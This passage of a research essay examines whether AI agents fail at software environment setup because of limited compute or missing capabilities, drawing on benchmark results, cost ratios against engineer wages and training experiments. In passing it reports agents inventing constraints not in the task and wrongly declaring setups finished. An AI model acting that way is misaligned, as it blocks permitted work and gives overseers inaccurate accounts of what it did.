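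McFadyen and colleagues also asked whether newer models solve tasks that older ones could not (*reach*), solve the same tasks more consistently (*reliability*), or solve them with fewer tokens (*efficiency*). They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, so a single lucky success did not count. They then estimated how each measure changed with the model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty.

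On TerminalBench, the estimates imply that the share of tasks within reach was about 25 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest. The newest model was also about 15 points more reliable on the tasks within its reach and used about a third fewer output tokens to solve them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of tasks within reach grew by only 3.5 points and reliability by 10, while output tokens fell by about a fifth.

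All six models had the same budgets and the same harness, so the budget can't explain why the older ones failed on tasks that the newer ones solved. An older model might have solved some of those tasks with 100 million tokens, but that would explain little about why a newer model could solve them within 10 million.

The compute explanation works better for reliability. When a model solves a task in two runs out of five, more attempts will usually produce a success, though this helps only if someone can recognise it. Newer models also make better use of long attempts. On TerminalBench, once models had begun to solve tasks at all, the success rates of newer models tended to rise faster with each tenfold increase in tokens than those of older models.

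### The plateau in SWE-Master

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of turns instead of tokens. They trained an open model with 32 billion weights to repair software and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Raising the limit from 25 to 150 turns improved its success rate substantially, to 61.4%, but the gains began to level off beyond 125 turns. Testing the agent with only 25 turns would therefore have badly underestimated it, though extending the limit to 300 would probably have added little. The researchers kept the context window at 128,000 tokens throughout, so a full window may have contributed to the plateau, and with compaction the plateau might have come at a different number of turns.

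Parallel attempts then raised success further, to 70.8%. Song and colleagues ran the agent eight times on each task and used a second model to predict which repair would pass the tests. At least one of the eight repairs was correct on 76.2% of the tasks, so a perfect selector would have added another 5.4 points. The agent failed all eight attempts on the remaining 23.8%, and for those tasks a lack of ability seems the more likely explanation.

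Song and colleagues saw a similar division while collecting training data. They had two other models attempt each of more than 27,000 repair tasks between 3 and 12 times. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. Longer runs also succeeded less often. This is partly because hard tasks take longer, so it doesn't prove that the extra turns did harm, but it does mean that a long run isn't a sign that the model is close to succeeding.

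An agent can also hit a limit for a reason that more compute would not fix. Early in one stage of training, about 20% of runs hit a limit before the agent submitted anything. When the researchers tested the unfinished work, they found that the agent had already fixed the problem in about 24.3% of those runs. It had kept writing and rerunning tests instead of submitting the fix, and it needed a reason to stop.

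### From ready-made environments to setup

None of these software results is about environment setup, because McFadyen and colleagues and Song and colleagues both gave their agents ready-made container images. The results don't show whether extra compute helps equally with setup.

There are reasons to expect extra compute to help more with setup. Setup produces many error messages, and AISI suggests that extra compute is most useful where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. Setup agents also tend to use far fewer tokens. *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared four setup agents with three different models, and their average use ranged from about 0.1 to 1.3 million tokens per task. AISI's 25% gain on software tasks came between 1 and 10 million tokens. If setup has a similar curve, many setup agents are still on the steep part of it.

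Other features of setup could reduce the benefit. A software repair mostly changes text files, which are easy to restore. Ding and Zhang used this to reduce the compute needed for repeated attempts, by resuming from a promising point in an earlier attempt. They only had to store the changes to the project's files, unless the agent had installed packages. In that case they had to rerun its earlier commands, and nearly every attempt at setup installs packages.

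Setup also involves a lot of waiting, which uses time but no tokens. On the database project frostdb, Shi and colleagues' basic agent spent 19.3 minutes on its first round before it found that the Go tools were missing. McFadyen and colleagues' harness stopped any command after three minutes. That limit may be reasonable on a machine that is already set up, but it would interrupt many installations no matter how many tokens the agent had left.

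### The nearest thing to a budget curve for setup

Nobody appears to have published a plot of how success on a setup benchmark changes with token budget. The closest substitute is an experiment by Shi and colleagues, who ran one inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in four ways on the 334 tasks of Multi-Docker-Eval.

| Way of working | Success | Cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, ordinary budget | 22.2% | $0.0144 | 57.4 minutes |
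| One attempt, larger budget | 25.1% | $0.0501 | 81.3 minutes |
| Five independent attempts in parallel | 24.8% | $0.0582 | 52.6 minutes |
| Several deliberately different routes in parallel | 30.8% | $0.0483 | 28.0 minutes |

Spending about 3.5 times as much on one attempt added 2.9 points. At that rate, a tenfold increase in spending would add only about 5 points, and the agent would still fail on more than two-thirds of the tasks.

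The ordinary agent submitted no environment for 68.6% of the tasks. In Shi and colleagues' system, that happens when an agent reaches its limit on rounds or time before it considers the setup complete. Most of the ordinary agent's failures were therefore unfinished runs, as the compute explanation predicts. But with the larger budget, the agent still submitted nothing for 64.1% of the tasks, so most of the runs that hit a limit were apparently not close to finishing. The default time limit was 90 minutes per task, and these runs already averaged 81.3 minutes. If that limit applied here too, some agents may have run out of time before they could spend the extra money.

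The results from the five independent attempts probably understate what parallel compute can do. Shi and colleagues accepted the first environment that any of the five agents declared finished, so one agent that wrongly declared success early could cancel four that might have succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues used a more generous rule for their parallel figures, counting a task as solved if any attempt worked.

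The fourth method was the most successful, and it cost slightly less than the single attempt with a larger budget. The model first plans several routes that differ in their assumptions, such as the starting image or the language version. Agents follow these routes in parallel, while the harness prepares repairs for commands that seem likely to fail. When Shi and colleagues fixed the number of routes, success rose from 22.2% with one route to 30.8% with three, and only slightly more with up to five. Most of the benefit came from trying a few different ideas, and extra compute helped little when the agent spent it continuing with the same idea. The advantage was smaller in C++, Java and Rust, where Shi and colleagues think the main difficulty is that projects don't fully specify what they need.

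Changing the model made a much larger difference. With GPT-5.5 in the same harness, success rose from 30.8% to 58.4%, while average token use fell from about 853,000 to 322,000, so the improvement did not require a larger token budget. It may well have needed more computation in total, because one model may use far more computation per token than another, and GPT-5.5 cost about $3.12 per task, compared with $0.05 for the original model.

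Even GPT-5.5 often stopped too soon. In SWE-Builder, the harness Fu and colleagues also used, the model submitted an environment for 60.8% of the tasks but was right on only 32.3%. In the wrong submissions, the agent treated the environment as finished and ended the run itself. A longer limit alone would not have helped, but a chance to resubmit might have, given how much agents gained from resubmitting on SWE-Bench Pro.

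The experiment with a larger budget tested only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at two budget levels. Newer models gained more from each increase in tokens on TerminalBench, so a stronger model might well gain more than 2.9 points on setup. Shi and colleagues did not report the same comparison for GPT-5.5.

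## Whether setup agents are short of budget

The larger budget Shi and colleagues gave their agent was about five cents per task, which is very little for a job that can take an engineer hours. Perhaps agents fail at setup because nobody spends enough on them. The natural way to judge what is enough is by what a person would cost to do the same work.

### Larger tasks and greater effort

An agent's token use can rise because the task is larger, and a larger task takes more steps whoever does it. It can also rise because the agent puts more effort into a task of the same size, for example by reasoning for longer or starting again more often. Only greater effort counts as inference scaling in the strict sense. A cost ratio separates the two:

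r = C / (w × h)

Here C is what the agent costs on a task, w is an engineer's hourly wage, and h is the number of hours the engineer would need. If the engineer earns $100 an hour, an agent that spends $2 on a one-hour task has a cost ratio of 2%, and so does an agent that spends $20 on a ten-hour task. Spending $20 on the one-hour task would count as greater effort, because it would raise the ratio to 20%.

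If setup agents cost 2% as much as an engineer, a company can multiply their budgets many times before the engineer becomes cheaper. More compute might still work if the agents already cost nearly as much as an engineer, but few companies would have a reason to buy it.

### Tokens per hour of human work

AISI studied how token use grows with task size, using 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens grew with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At that rate, a task ten times as long would need five to ten times as many tokens, so tokens per hour of human work would stay level or fall as tasks get longer.

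AISI also offers a rule of thumb that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. That growth is steeper than the exponent implies. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task needs 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which would be hundreds of thousands at most. The two statements would be consistent if the exponent described how human time grows with tokens, since a task ten times as long would then need 10 to 27 times as many tokens. AISI doesn't say which direction it means, and it describes the underlying work as forthcoming. *Think Fast* (2026) separately estimates that a tenfold increase in human time requires about 15 times as many reasoning tokens, which also suggests steeper growth, but its estimate comes from models answering questions, not from agents working on a machine.

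AISI warns that tasks vary a lot around the trend and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Its data also leave out every task that no agent solved. The variation looks large in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ran eight models four times each on the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Experts had estimated how long each repair would take a developer. The rank correlation between those estimates and the tokens agents used was only 0.32, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. About 7% of the repairs rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average repair rated over an hour.

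For a half-hour setup, the rule of thumb implies roughly 400,000 tokens or more. The setup agents that Shi and colleagues compared averaged between 100,000 and 1.3 million tokens, so some used less than that and others used far more. Token counts alone therefore don't show whether setup agents are short of budget, and costs in dollars are more informative.

### The dispute over hourly costs

If agents already cost nearly as much as humans, there would be little room to spend more on them. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the best agents were approaching human cost. He used METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A METR chart shows how each model's horizon grows as the budget per task increases. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to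 get an hourly cost, and compared it with the chart's figure of about $120 an hour for a human engineer.

The models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3) at the cheapest point on each curve. Past that point, the curves flatten and the hourly cost climbs. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that some of the progress METR measures comes from spending that cannot keep growing. He acknowledged that he had data on only a few models and that the prices for OpenAI's newer ones were estimates, possibly several times too high.

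A later reply reanalyzed METR's records task by task and reached the opposite conclusion. Successful runs on tasks near each model's horizon cost about 3% of what a person would cost, with no upward trend in newer models. Even when the reply counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, the horizon doubled about every three months.

The two sides disagree because Ord divides the spending in METR's chart by the model's horizon. That spending is a cap that applies to every task, and the horizon depends partly on the model's successes at much longer tasks. For GPT-5, Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the cap has to exceed $10 before the horizon gets that long.

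This objection holds for the cost of a typical success, but the 3% figure is also biased because it counts only successes, and on long tasks agents probably succeed at the cheaper ones. Users also pay for failures. Including those raised the costs of several reasoning models, but costs still showed no upward trend.

Prices also fall after a model comes out. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, responds to a related essay by Ord and points out that he looked only at models that were the best available when they were released. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, as smaller models catch up, hardware improves and models need fewer tokens. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI adds that the decline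 may slow down, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

One benchmark gives limited evidence of how fast the price of setup has fallen. Li and colleagues ran their harness on 420 Python projects with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, at $0.42 per task, and with GPT-5.4, from March 2026, at $0.21. The success rate rose from 87.1% to 94.0%. The price halved in 16 months, which is slower than Epoch AI's estimate, but the newer model was also better, so the price of matching GPT-4o's success rate probably fell further.

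### What a setup costs next to an engineer

If an engineer takes half an hour to set up a project and costs $120 an hour, the figure from METR's chart, the setup costs $60. Li and colleagues report that agents cost between $0.12 and $10.20 on SetupBench's 54 repository tasks.

When the agent fails, someone still has to do the job. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the engineer takes over after every failure, the expected total is

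total = C + (1 − p) × $60.

| Agent | Model cost per task | Share of $60 | Tasks solved | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | $10.20 | 17% | 57.4% | $36 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4.1 | $2.20 | 3.7% | 46.3% | $34 |
| HerAgent, GPT-4.1 | $0.12 | 0.2% | 70.4% | $18 |
| HerAgent, GPT-5.4 | $0.30 | 0.5% | 90.7% | $6 |

HerAgent's success rates allow three attempts per task, and its listed cost may cover only one, so the last column uses three times that cost. Even so, the engineer's time on the failures makes up most of the expected total in every row. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the most expensive agent, the model accounts for about $10 of the $36.

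Each percentage point of success is worth 60 cents of the engineer's time, so extra compute is worth buying even when it improves success only slightly. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the larger budget cost an extra 3.6 cents per task and raised the success rate by 2.9 percentage points. If those setups also take an engineer half an hour, the gain is worth $1.74 per task, nearly 50 times the extra cost.

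The wage and the half hour are assumptions, and changing them matters mainly for the most expensive agent, Claude 4 Sonnet. At $30 an hour, its $10.20 would be 68% of the engineer's cost, while HerAgent's costs would be 2% or less. If the setup took three hours at $120 an hour, all four agents would cost under 3%. The figures also leave out the cost of the machines the agents run on, which could matter for research code that needs GPUs, and the time someone spends finding out that a setup is wrong. *ACEM* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the cost of software work by agents, calls the size of model costs relative to human labour an unsettled empirical question. For ordinary repository setup, though, agents cost so much less than engineers that a company could usually afford to spend several times more on them.

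### Why much of the budget goes unspent

Agents often don't use their full budget. Li and colleagues allowed HerAgent up to 20 repairs per attempt, but failed projects averaged only 1.4 to 7.2 repairs across the four benchmarks, so the limit didn't stop most of these runs. Using the remaining repairs might not have rescued them, however. On the Python benchmark, failed projects had already used more than three times as many repairs as successful ones (7.2 against 2.1).

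HerAgent left some of its budget unused because it stopped once its own checks passed, even when the environment was wrong. With GPT-5.4, those checks passed on 52 of the 54 SetupBench tasks, but the benchmark's check passed on only 49. HerAgent therefore stopped too early on three of the five unsolved tasks, and a higher repair limit would have made no difference to them.

The best evidence that agents use too little compute comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose plain agents often gave up after one failed attempt. Codex with GPT-4.1 wrote an average of only about 300 tokens per project, roughly enough for one short installation file. With the same model, the researchers' own harness wrote about 105,000 tokens and worked for 32 minutes instead of 46 seconds. This raised the cost per project from $0.75 to $2.66 and the number of images that built and started from 21 to 48 out of 54. With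 Claude Opus 4, the harness cost $10.50, compared with $0.58 for plain Claude Code, and the number of images that built and started rose from 25 to 49.

But the harness also changed how the agent planned and repaired its work, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from spending more. The harness's failed runs also didn't consistently cost less than its successful ones. Its averages imply that failed runs with GPT-4.1 cost about $5.30 each, compared with $2.33 for successful ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed runs cost about $1.40 and successful ones about $3.36.

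Li and colleagues came closer to holding spending fixed when they tested altered versions of HerAgent, all using GPT-5.4 on the same SetupBench tasks. Three versions cost between $0.31 and $0.37 per task but had success rates of 90.7%, 48.1% and 46.3%, and the most expensive of the three did worst. In these tests, how the agent organised its work affected success far more than small differences in spending did.

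Agents also waste much of the budget they use. Arora and colleagues found that 38% to 89% of agents' actions on SetupBench were unnecessary by an expert's standard. At the upper end, the agent took about nine times as many actions as the job required, so a less wasteful agent could have done far more within the same budget. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on the same repair by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the lowest-cost run to the next and then levelled off, while the higher-cost runs reopened and re-edited the same files more often.

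An agent given more tokens may spend them on the plan it already has. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that were training another model. Agents that could draw on earlier experience used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the basic agent. The extra tokens clearly improved results on school arithmetic and short programming problems, mostly early on. On a harder set of competition mathematics problems, about 14 million more tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents had spent the tokens refining the strategy they started with. A setup agent that keeps reinstalling DataHub's frontend packages under Node 17 could likewise use up any budget.

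## The explanation from missing capabilities

An agent that tried every version of Node would eventually get DataHub's frontend to start, even if it didn't understand what OpenSSL had to do with the problem. With unlimited compute and a reliable way to check the result, blind search can solve almost any setup problem. This makes it hard to define what it means for a model to lack a capability.

Suppose a project needs 20 packages, each package has 5 available versions, and only one combination works. There are 5^20 combinations, or about 9.5 × 10^13, so an agent that tried them all at one minute each would need about 180 million years. It could solve the task in principle but not in practice. An agent that can work out from each error message which package is at fault would need at most 80 replacements, because each package has at most 4 wrong versions. That would take less than an hour and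 a half, which is practical. This second estimate is optimistic because real packages constrain one another, but the difference is too large for such details to matter much.

### A test for a capability gap

A capability gap therefore has to be relative to a budget. Let p(B, H) be the probability that a model completes a particular setup with budget B in harness H. The model has a gap on that setup if the setup is feasible and

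p(B, H) < 10% for every B up to B_max and every reasonable H.

The 10% is arbitrary, and any low figure would do. B_max is the most that anyone would sensibly pay for the setup. A natural choice is what an engineer would cost, which is about $60 for a half-hour setup. A setup is feasible if someone has completed it on the same kind of machine with the same access, so failing for lack of a necessary password doesn't count as a capability gap. A reasonable harness can manage the model's memory, run checks and restart failed attempts. It can't include instructions for the particular project, because then a person has already done the hard part.

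The budget covers repeated attempts. If attempts are independent and someone can recognise a success, k attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds 1% of the time at 30 cents an attempt can make 200 attempts for $60, with about an 87% chance that at least one works. At $10.20 an attempt, the price of the most expensive agent on SetupBench, $60 buys only five attempts, and the chance is about 5%. Whether a low success rate amounts to a gap therefore depends on the price per attempt, and falling prices can close a gap without any improvement in the model.

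The test also needs more attempts than researchers usually make. A model with a 30% chance of success will fail three times in a row about a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 10%, a researcher would have to see 29 failures in a row.

### The argument from missing abilities

The case for a capability gap goes roughly like this:

1. Setup requires an agent to plan the order of the steps, trace a late error to an early cause, turn a diagnosis into a repair, keep track of the machine's state, and recognise when the job is done.
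2. Current models are weak in at least one of these abilities.
3. No practical amount of extra compute makes up for that weakness under any reasonable harness.
4. Therefore, agents fail at some feasible setups whatever their budget, and people have to supply the missing ability as scaffolding.

Most studies of failed setups provide evidence of a weakness in the model, but they rarely test whether more attempts or a different harness would make up for it. The model may therefore have the capability they describe as missing but use it unreliably.

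### Turning a diagnosis into a repair

The most detailed attempt to separate these abilities is EnConda-Bench, which Kuang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. A normal benchmark records only whether the finished environment works. Kuang and colleagues planted the errors themselves so that they could see where an agent went wrong.

The researchers began with 323 projects whose READMEs, or instruction files, were known to work. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro edited each README slightly to introduce two errors, such as a wrong package version, a misspelled file path, or a step in the wrong place. The same models recorded what each error was and how to fix it. To check that an error mattered, the researchers had a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, write a setup script that followed the faulty README exactly, and they discarded the error if the script still worked.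 They avoided stronger models because a strong model might fix the mistake without being told to. After a model and people filtered the errors again, the researchers split and combined them to produce 4,201 READMEs containing 9,471 errors in total.

The benchmark is meant to assess four abilities: planning the setup, perceiving what is wrong, using feedback to work out a repair, and acting on it, but it has no separate score for planning. It scores whether the agent identifies the right type of error, describes the error correctly, suggests a correct fix, and produces a script that builds the environment and passes the tests. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4 with no harness, with OpenHands, and with the setup agent Repo2Run. The score for error types is an F1 score, which is high only if the agent finds most of the real errors and reports few false ones.

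| Harness | Error type (F1) | Correct description | Correct fix | Working environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| OpenHands | 60.1 | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run | 60.6 | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

Results are weakest for the working environment in every row. Kuang and colleagues conclude that agents can locate errors but struggle to use feedback to fix them. In their examples, an agent diagnosed an error and suggested the right command, but then left it out of its script or introduced a new fault.

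But for Repo2Run's agent and OpenHands, the need to get several fixes right could account for most of the drop in the last column, and they may have little separate weakness in carrying out the fixes. The READMEs contain 2.25 errors on average, and one unfixed error is enough to break the environment. An agent that fixes each error with a probability of 47.3%, independently of the others, will fix both errors in a two-error README about 22% of the time. Repo2Run's agent produced a working environment 22.9% of the time. The same calculation for OpenHands gives 13%, and its actual rate was 10.6%. Without a harness, the calculation gives 8% but the model managed only 3.1%, probably because it wrote its script without seeing any of it run.

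Claude is more clearly weak at turning a diagnosis into a fix, but only in some harnesses. In OpenHands, it described 54.2% of the errors correctly and fixed 36.1%. In Repo2Run, it described slightly fewer correctly but fixed far more. The model's weights were the same in both harnesses, so it was capable of many repairs that it didn't make in OpenHands. The larger problem in both harnesses was that nearly half of the diagnoses were wrong.

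EnConda-Bench also offers a little evidence about compute. Agents that wrote more tokens usually described the errors better, but they didn't consistently produce more working environments. With no harness, Claude used three times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3, but their success rates differed by only 0.2 points. The comparison is between different models, not one model with different token budgets, so it can't settle whether extra tokens would help. Repo2Run made better use of additional tokens than the other harnesses did. All the models date from the first half of 2025. Two of them also wrote the errors, which may have made those errors easier for them to recognise.

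### Planning the steps and tracing errors back

Models seem fairly good at planning. HerAgent has its model write the whole sequence of stages before any of them runs, and Li and colleagues report that between 33.3% and 59.3% of successful runs, depending on the benchmark, worked with the original plan and needed no repairs.

A plan can still fail because the model doesn't have the information it needs. The agent in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* set up 44 projects when it could revise its work and only 11 when it could not. In *PIPer*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) examined 40 setup scripts that GPT-4o had written in one go, only two of which had worked. In ten of the projects, the code used packages that the configuration files didn't list. The model had received those files, the README and a list of folders, but not the code, so a person with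 the same information would have missed those packages too. Only one of the problems the researchers identified was clearly about the order of steps. In two projects, an outdated lock file had to be regenerated before anything else.

Tracing a late error to an early cause is harder, and the DataHub example makes it look like the main obstacle. Li and colleagues describe a similar case with the database Apache Cassandra. The fifth stage of the setup failed when the agent tried to run Cassandra's administration tool. HerAgent's model traced the problem to the third stage, where it had installed a Python driver in an unsuitable way. The harness restored the machine to its state after the second stage, the model changed the driver and added some missing packages, and the remaining stages worked. With simpler versions of the harness, which ran one command at a time, the agent tended to keep patching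 the administration tool without fixing the driver.

Across the four benchmarks, HerAgent went back to an earlier stage in 20 cases and succeeded in 14 of them. So models can often trace an error back when the harness prompts them to consider earlier stages. The study doesn't show how often they should have gone back and didn't. But every version of the harness in this comparison used GPT-5.4, so the failure to look further back isn't fixed in the model's weights.

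### Tracking the machine and knowing when to stop

Arora and colleagues found three recurring kinds of failure when OpenHands attempted their SetupBench tasks in 2025. Agents installed only some of the tools a developer would need. They invented constraints that were not part of the task. They also made changes that did not persist, so a person could not continue working from the state the agent left behind. For example, an agent might set a program's location only in its own terminal session, so the program can't be found when somebody opens a new terminal.

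None of these failures seems to come from too few tokens, because an agent has no reason to keep trying once it has concluded that it is finished or that something is forbidden. But they don't look like strict capability gaps either. A harness could include instructions to install the test tools and check the work from a new terminal, and the instructions wouldn't need to be specific to the project. In nine of the 40 scripts that Kovrigin and colleagues studied, GPT-4o similarly left out an optional group of development packages. It had installed other packages from the same configuration files without trouble, so it could probably have installed these too.

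Arora and colleagues' finding that 38% to 89% of actions were unnecessary is harder to classify. The unnecessary actions reflect a weakness of the model, or of the model and OpenHands together, but they look like a shortage of compute when they use up a run's limit. Either more compute or better judgment could let such a run finish, so an experiment that varied only one of them would make that one look like the explanation.

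More compute probably does least to improve an agent's ability to recognise when the job is done, and even GPT-5.5 was often wrong about this in SWE-Builder.

### What was wrong in 904 failures

Li and colleagues also classified HerAgent's failures by cause. They began with 1,019 failure records and removed those with outside causes, such as network faults, missing credentials or unsuitable hardware. GPT-5.4 suggested a cause for each of the remaining 904, and two researchers then independently assigned their own labels. They agreed on about 70% of the records before discussing the rest, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

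| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing dependencies | 45.6% | The build of pandas, a data analysis package, could not find one of its build tools |
| Conflicting dependencies | 17.5% | Two parts of a project required incompatible versions of Flask, a web framework |
| Faulty scripts or files | 12.5% | The agent wrote a line of Python with a syntax error |
| Wrong final check | 12.5% | The test tool tried to run a template as if it were finished code |
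| Missing system software | 6.3% | A Python audio package was present, but the system library it relied on was not |
| Wrong language or build tool version | 4.6% | A project needed a newer version of Cargo, the Rust build tool |
| Incomplete test setup | 1.0% | Tests needed a setting that the agent had not supplied |

The DataHub setup was spoiled by a wrong version of a language runtime. The category that includes this mistake makes up only 4.6% of the failures, and missing packages are ten times as common. A missing package is usually the easiest fault to repair because the error message tends to identify it, so many of these agents may have needed only another round or two. Conflicting dependencies are more like the version search, because the number of possibilities grows quickly and the agent has to reason about which to try.

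But the labels describe what was wrong with the machine, not why the agent didn't fix it. An agent might fail to install a package because it ran out of repair attempts, misread the error message, or stopped before any message appeared. The records also cover four models, and Li and colleagues' counts of successful attempts imply that most of the failed attempts came from the three older ones. The list may therefore be a poor guide to how GPT-5.4 fails.

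### Tasks that agents solve only some of the time

A more direct way to look for capability gaps is to check whether the agent ever solves a given task. Li and colleagues ran HerAgent with GPT-5.4 three times on each of 564 tasks from the four benchmarks. Their counts add up to 327 tasks solved in all three runs, 194 in one or two, and 43 in none.

The 43 tasks that the agent never solved produced 129 of its 340 failed attempts, or 38%. The other 62% were on tasks that the same model completed in another attempt with the same harness and limits, so a missing ability can't easily explain them. The 38% is probably too high an estimate of the share caused by missing capabilities, because three failures on a task are weak evidence that the agent can't do it, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

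One success with HerAgent is good evidence that the model can do the task, even though HerAgent helps it a good deal. A model has a capability gap only if it fails under every reasonable harness, and HerAgent is a reasonable one because it has no instructions written for particular projects. But someone had to build HerAgent, so a model can have no capability gap on a project and still need human-built scaffolding to set it up.

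Older models left more tasks unsolved than newer ones in the same harness, as on TerminalBench. The four benchmarks that Li and colleagues used consist mostly of ordinary open-source projects. The 19 feasible tasks in *DeployBench* that no model solved are better candidates for a real gap in capability, though the agents had at most an hour for each.

### Training models on setup

If agents fail because of their weights, changing the weights should help even with the same budget and harness. Two groups have tried this.

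Kovrigin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on consumer hardware, to write setup scripts for Python projects. They first trained it to imitate 2,500 scripts that a larger model from the same family had written and that had run without an error. They then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model receives a score for each answer and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Running every script would have been slow, so GPT-4.1 predicted the results. An empty answer scored −1, a script predicted to end in an error scored 0, and any other script scored up to 1, losing 0.01 for each import predicted to still be missing.

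The researchers tested the resulting model, PIPer, on the 329 Python projects in EnvBench. Each model wrote one script per attempt and could not run anything.

| Model | Projects solved per attempt (average) | Solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 2.6 | 8 |
| PIPer | 19 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 43 |

Training multiplied the success rate by about seven without a larger budget. Five attempts by the original model solved fewer projects than one attempt by the trained model. PIPer was trained on most of these projects, but it also improved on 96 that were held out of training, where the average rose from 0.2 to 5.2. On the 420 projects from the Repo2Run benchmark, the number solved at least once in five attempts rose from 32 to 103.

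The new skill was narrow. On an early version of Terminal-Bench, the original model solved 8 of 80 command-line tasks within ten attempts, and PIPer solved 4. A version trained only by imitation solved 2, and one trained only by reinforcement learning solved 9. The numbers are small, but learning to copy complete scripts may have made the model worse at working step by step, which is how most setup agents work.

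In *DockSmith*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead trained a larger model, a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights, to imitate step-by-step records of successful setups, including the build errors and repairs. Its success rate on Multi-Docker-Eval rose from 19.46% to 39.72%, slightly above the best model in Fu and colleagues' original tests and above the 32.3% that Shi and colleagues later reported for GPT-5.5 in SWE-Builder. The two groups used essentially the same harness, though their limits may have differed. If the comparison is fair, a relatively small model trained on setup did better than a much stronger general one.

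The budget was not quite constant here, because the model read about 38% more tokens per task after training and wrote nearly twice as many. The extra tokens probably explain only a small part of the improvement, since Shi and colleagues gained little by giving a different model a far larger budget.

Training helped much more in some languages than in others. Success rose from 11.67% to 51.67% in JavaScript and from 6.67% to 41.11% in PHP, but reached only 19.05% in Java and 15.56% in C++, and stayed at 20.00% in C. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to compilers and system libraries, which vary more between projects than JavaScript's standard tools do. Their training carried over to other tasks, unlike PIPer's. Adding setup records to the training data for software repair raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by up to 3.37 points compared with training on repairs alone.

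Training narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. DockSmith still fails on about 60% of its benchmark, and PIPer fails on more than 90% of EnvBench.

### Whether training adds anything new

Some researchers doubt that this kind of training gives a model new abilities. Perhaps the original model could already write the right script but rarely did, and training only made it do so more often. In that case, the original model would match the trained one with enough attempts, and training would be a way of saving compute.

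Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic in the May 2025 podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* He described a Tsinghua University paper as finding that a base model, given enough tries, could answer questions as well as a model trained to reason. Douglas replied that the experiments had probably used very little reinforcement learning compared with the computation used to train the original models. He pointed to DeepMind's Go and chess programs, which learned to play better than any human from only the results of their games. In his view, reinforcement learning can add knowledge, provided the model succeeds often enough to have something to learn from.

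PIPer's results are consistent with both sides. With one attempt each, the trained model solved about 7.3 times as many projects as the original. With five attempts each, it solved 3.4 times as many. The ratio shrank, as the objection predicts, but the difference grew slightly, from about 16 projects to 19, and Kovrigin and colleagues didn't test more than five attempts. They also trained PIPer to imitate a larger model, which could have taught it new facts about packages.

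For setup, the disagreement matters less than how many attempts the original model would need to write the right script, and whether anyone would pay for them. A model that would succeed once in a million attempts has the ability only in the sense that blind search has it. Bricken argued similarly in the interview that a real task allows so many possible actions that getting a model to concentrate on the sensible ones is most of what matters. But if the original model succeeds once in five attempts, a company can choose between training and extra compute based on which is cheaper.

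### Feedback loops since 2025

In the same interview, Douglas said that agents could handle intellectually difficult problems if the problems were well defined, though a year earlier he had blamed reliability for holding agents back. He now thought they did worse when a task was vague or required a lot of discovery and trial and error. He said agents are "pretty good" with a good feedback loop but "struggle a bit" without one. Bricken still thought that the main problem was reliability.

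Setup is a mixed case for Douglas's view. It requires a lot of discovery, and the machine provides plenty of feedback on individual commands, but feedback on whether the whole project works comes late, if at all. The agent often has to build its own feedback loop by deciding what to test.

Models have since become better at this, at least on some tasks. In HerAgent, GPT-5.4 writes its own checks for each stage, and when those checks passed on SetupBench, the benchmark's hidden check also passed in 49 of 52 cases. GPT-5.5 did much worse in SWE-Builder, where it had to write a new test that distinguished broken code from fixed code. SetupBench projects usually have an obvious way to show that they work, such as starting the program or running existing tests. So Douglas's description still seems right when the agent has to invent the test, but out of date for many setups where it only has to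 find one.

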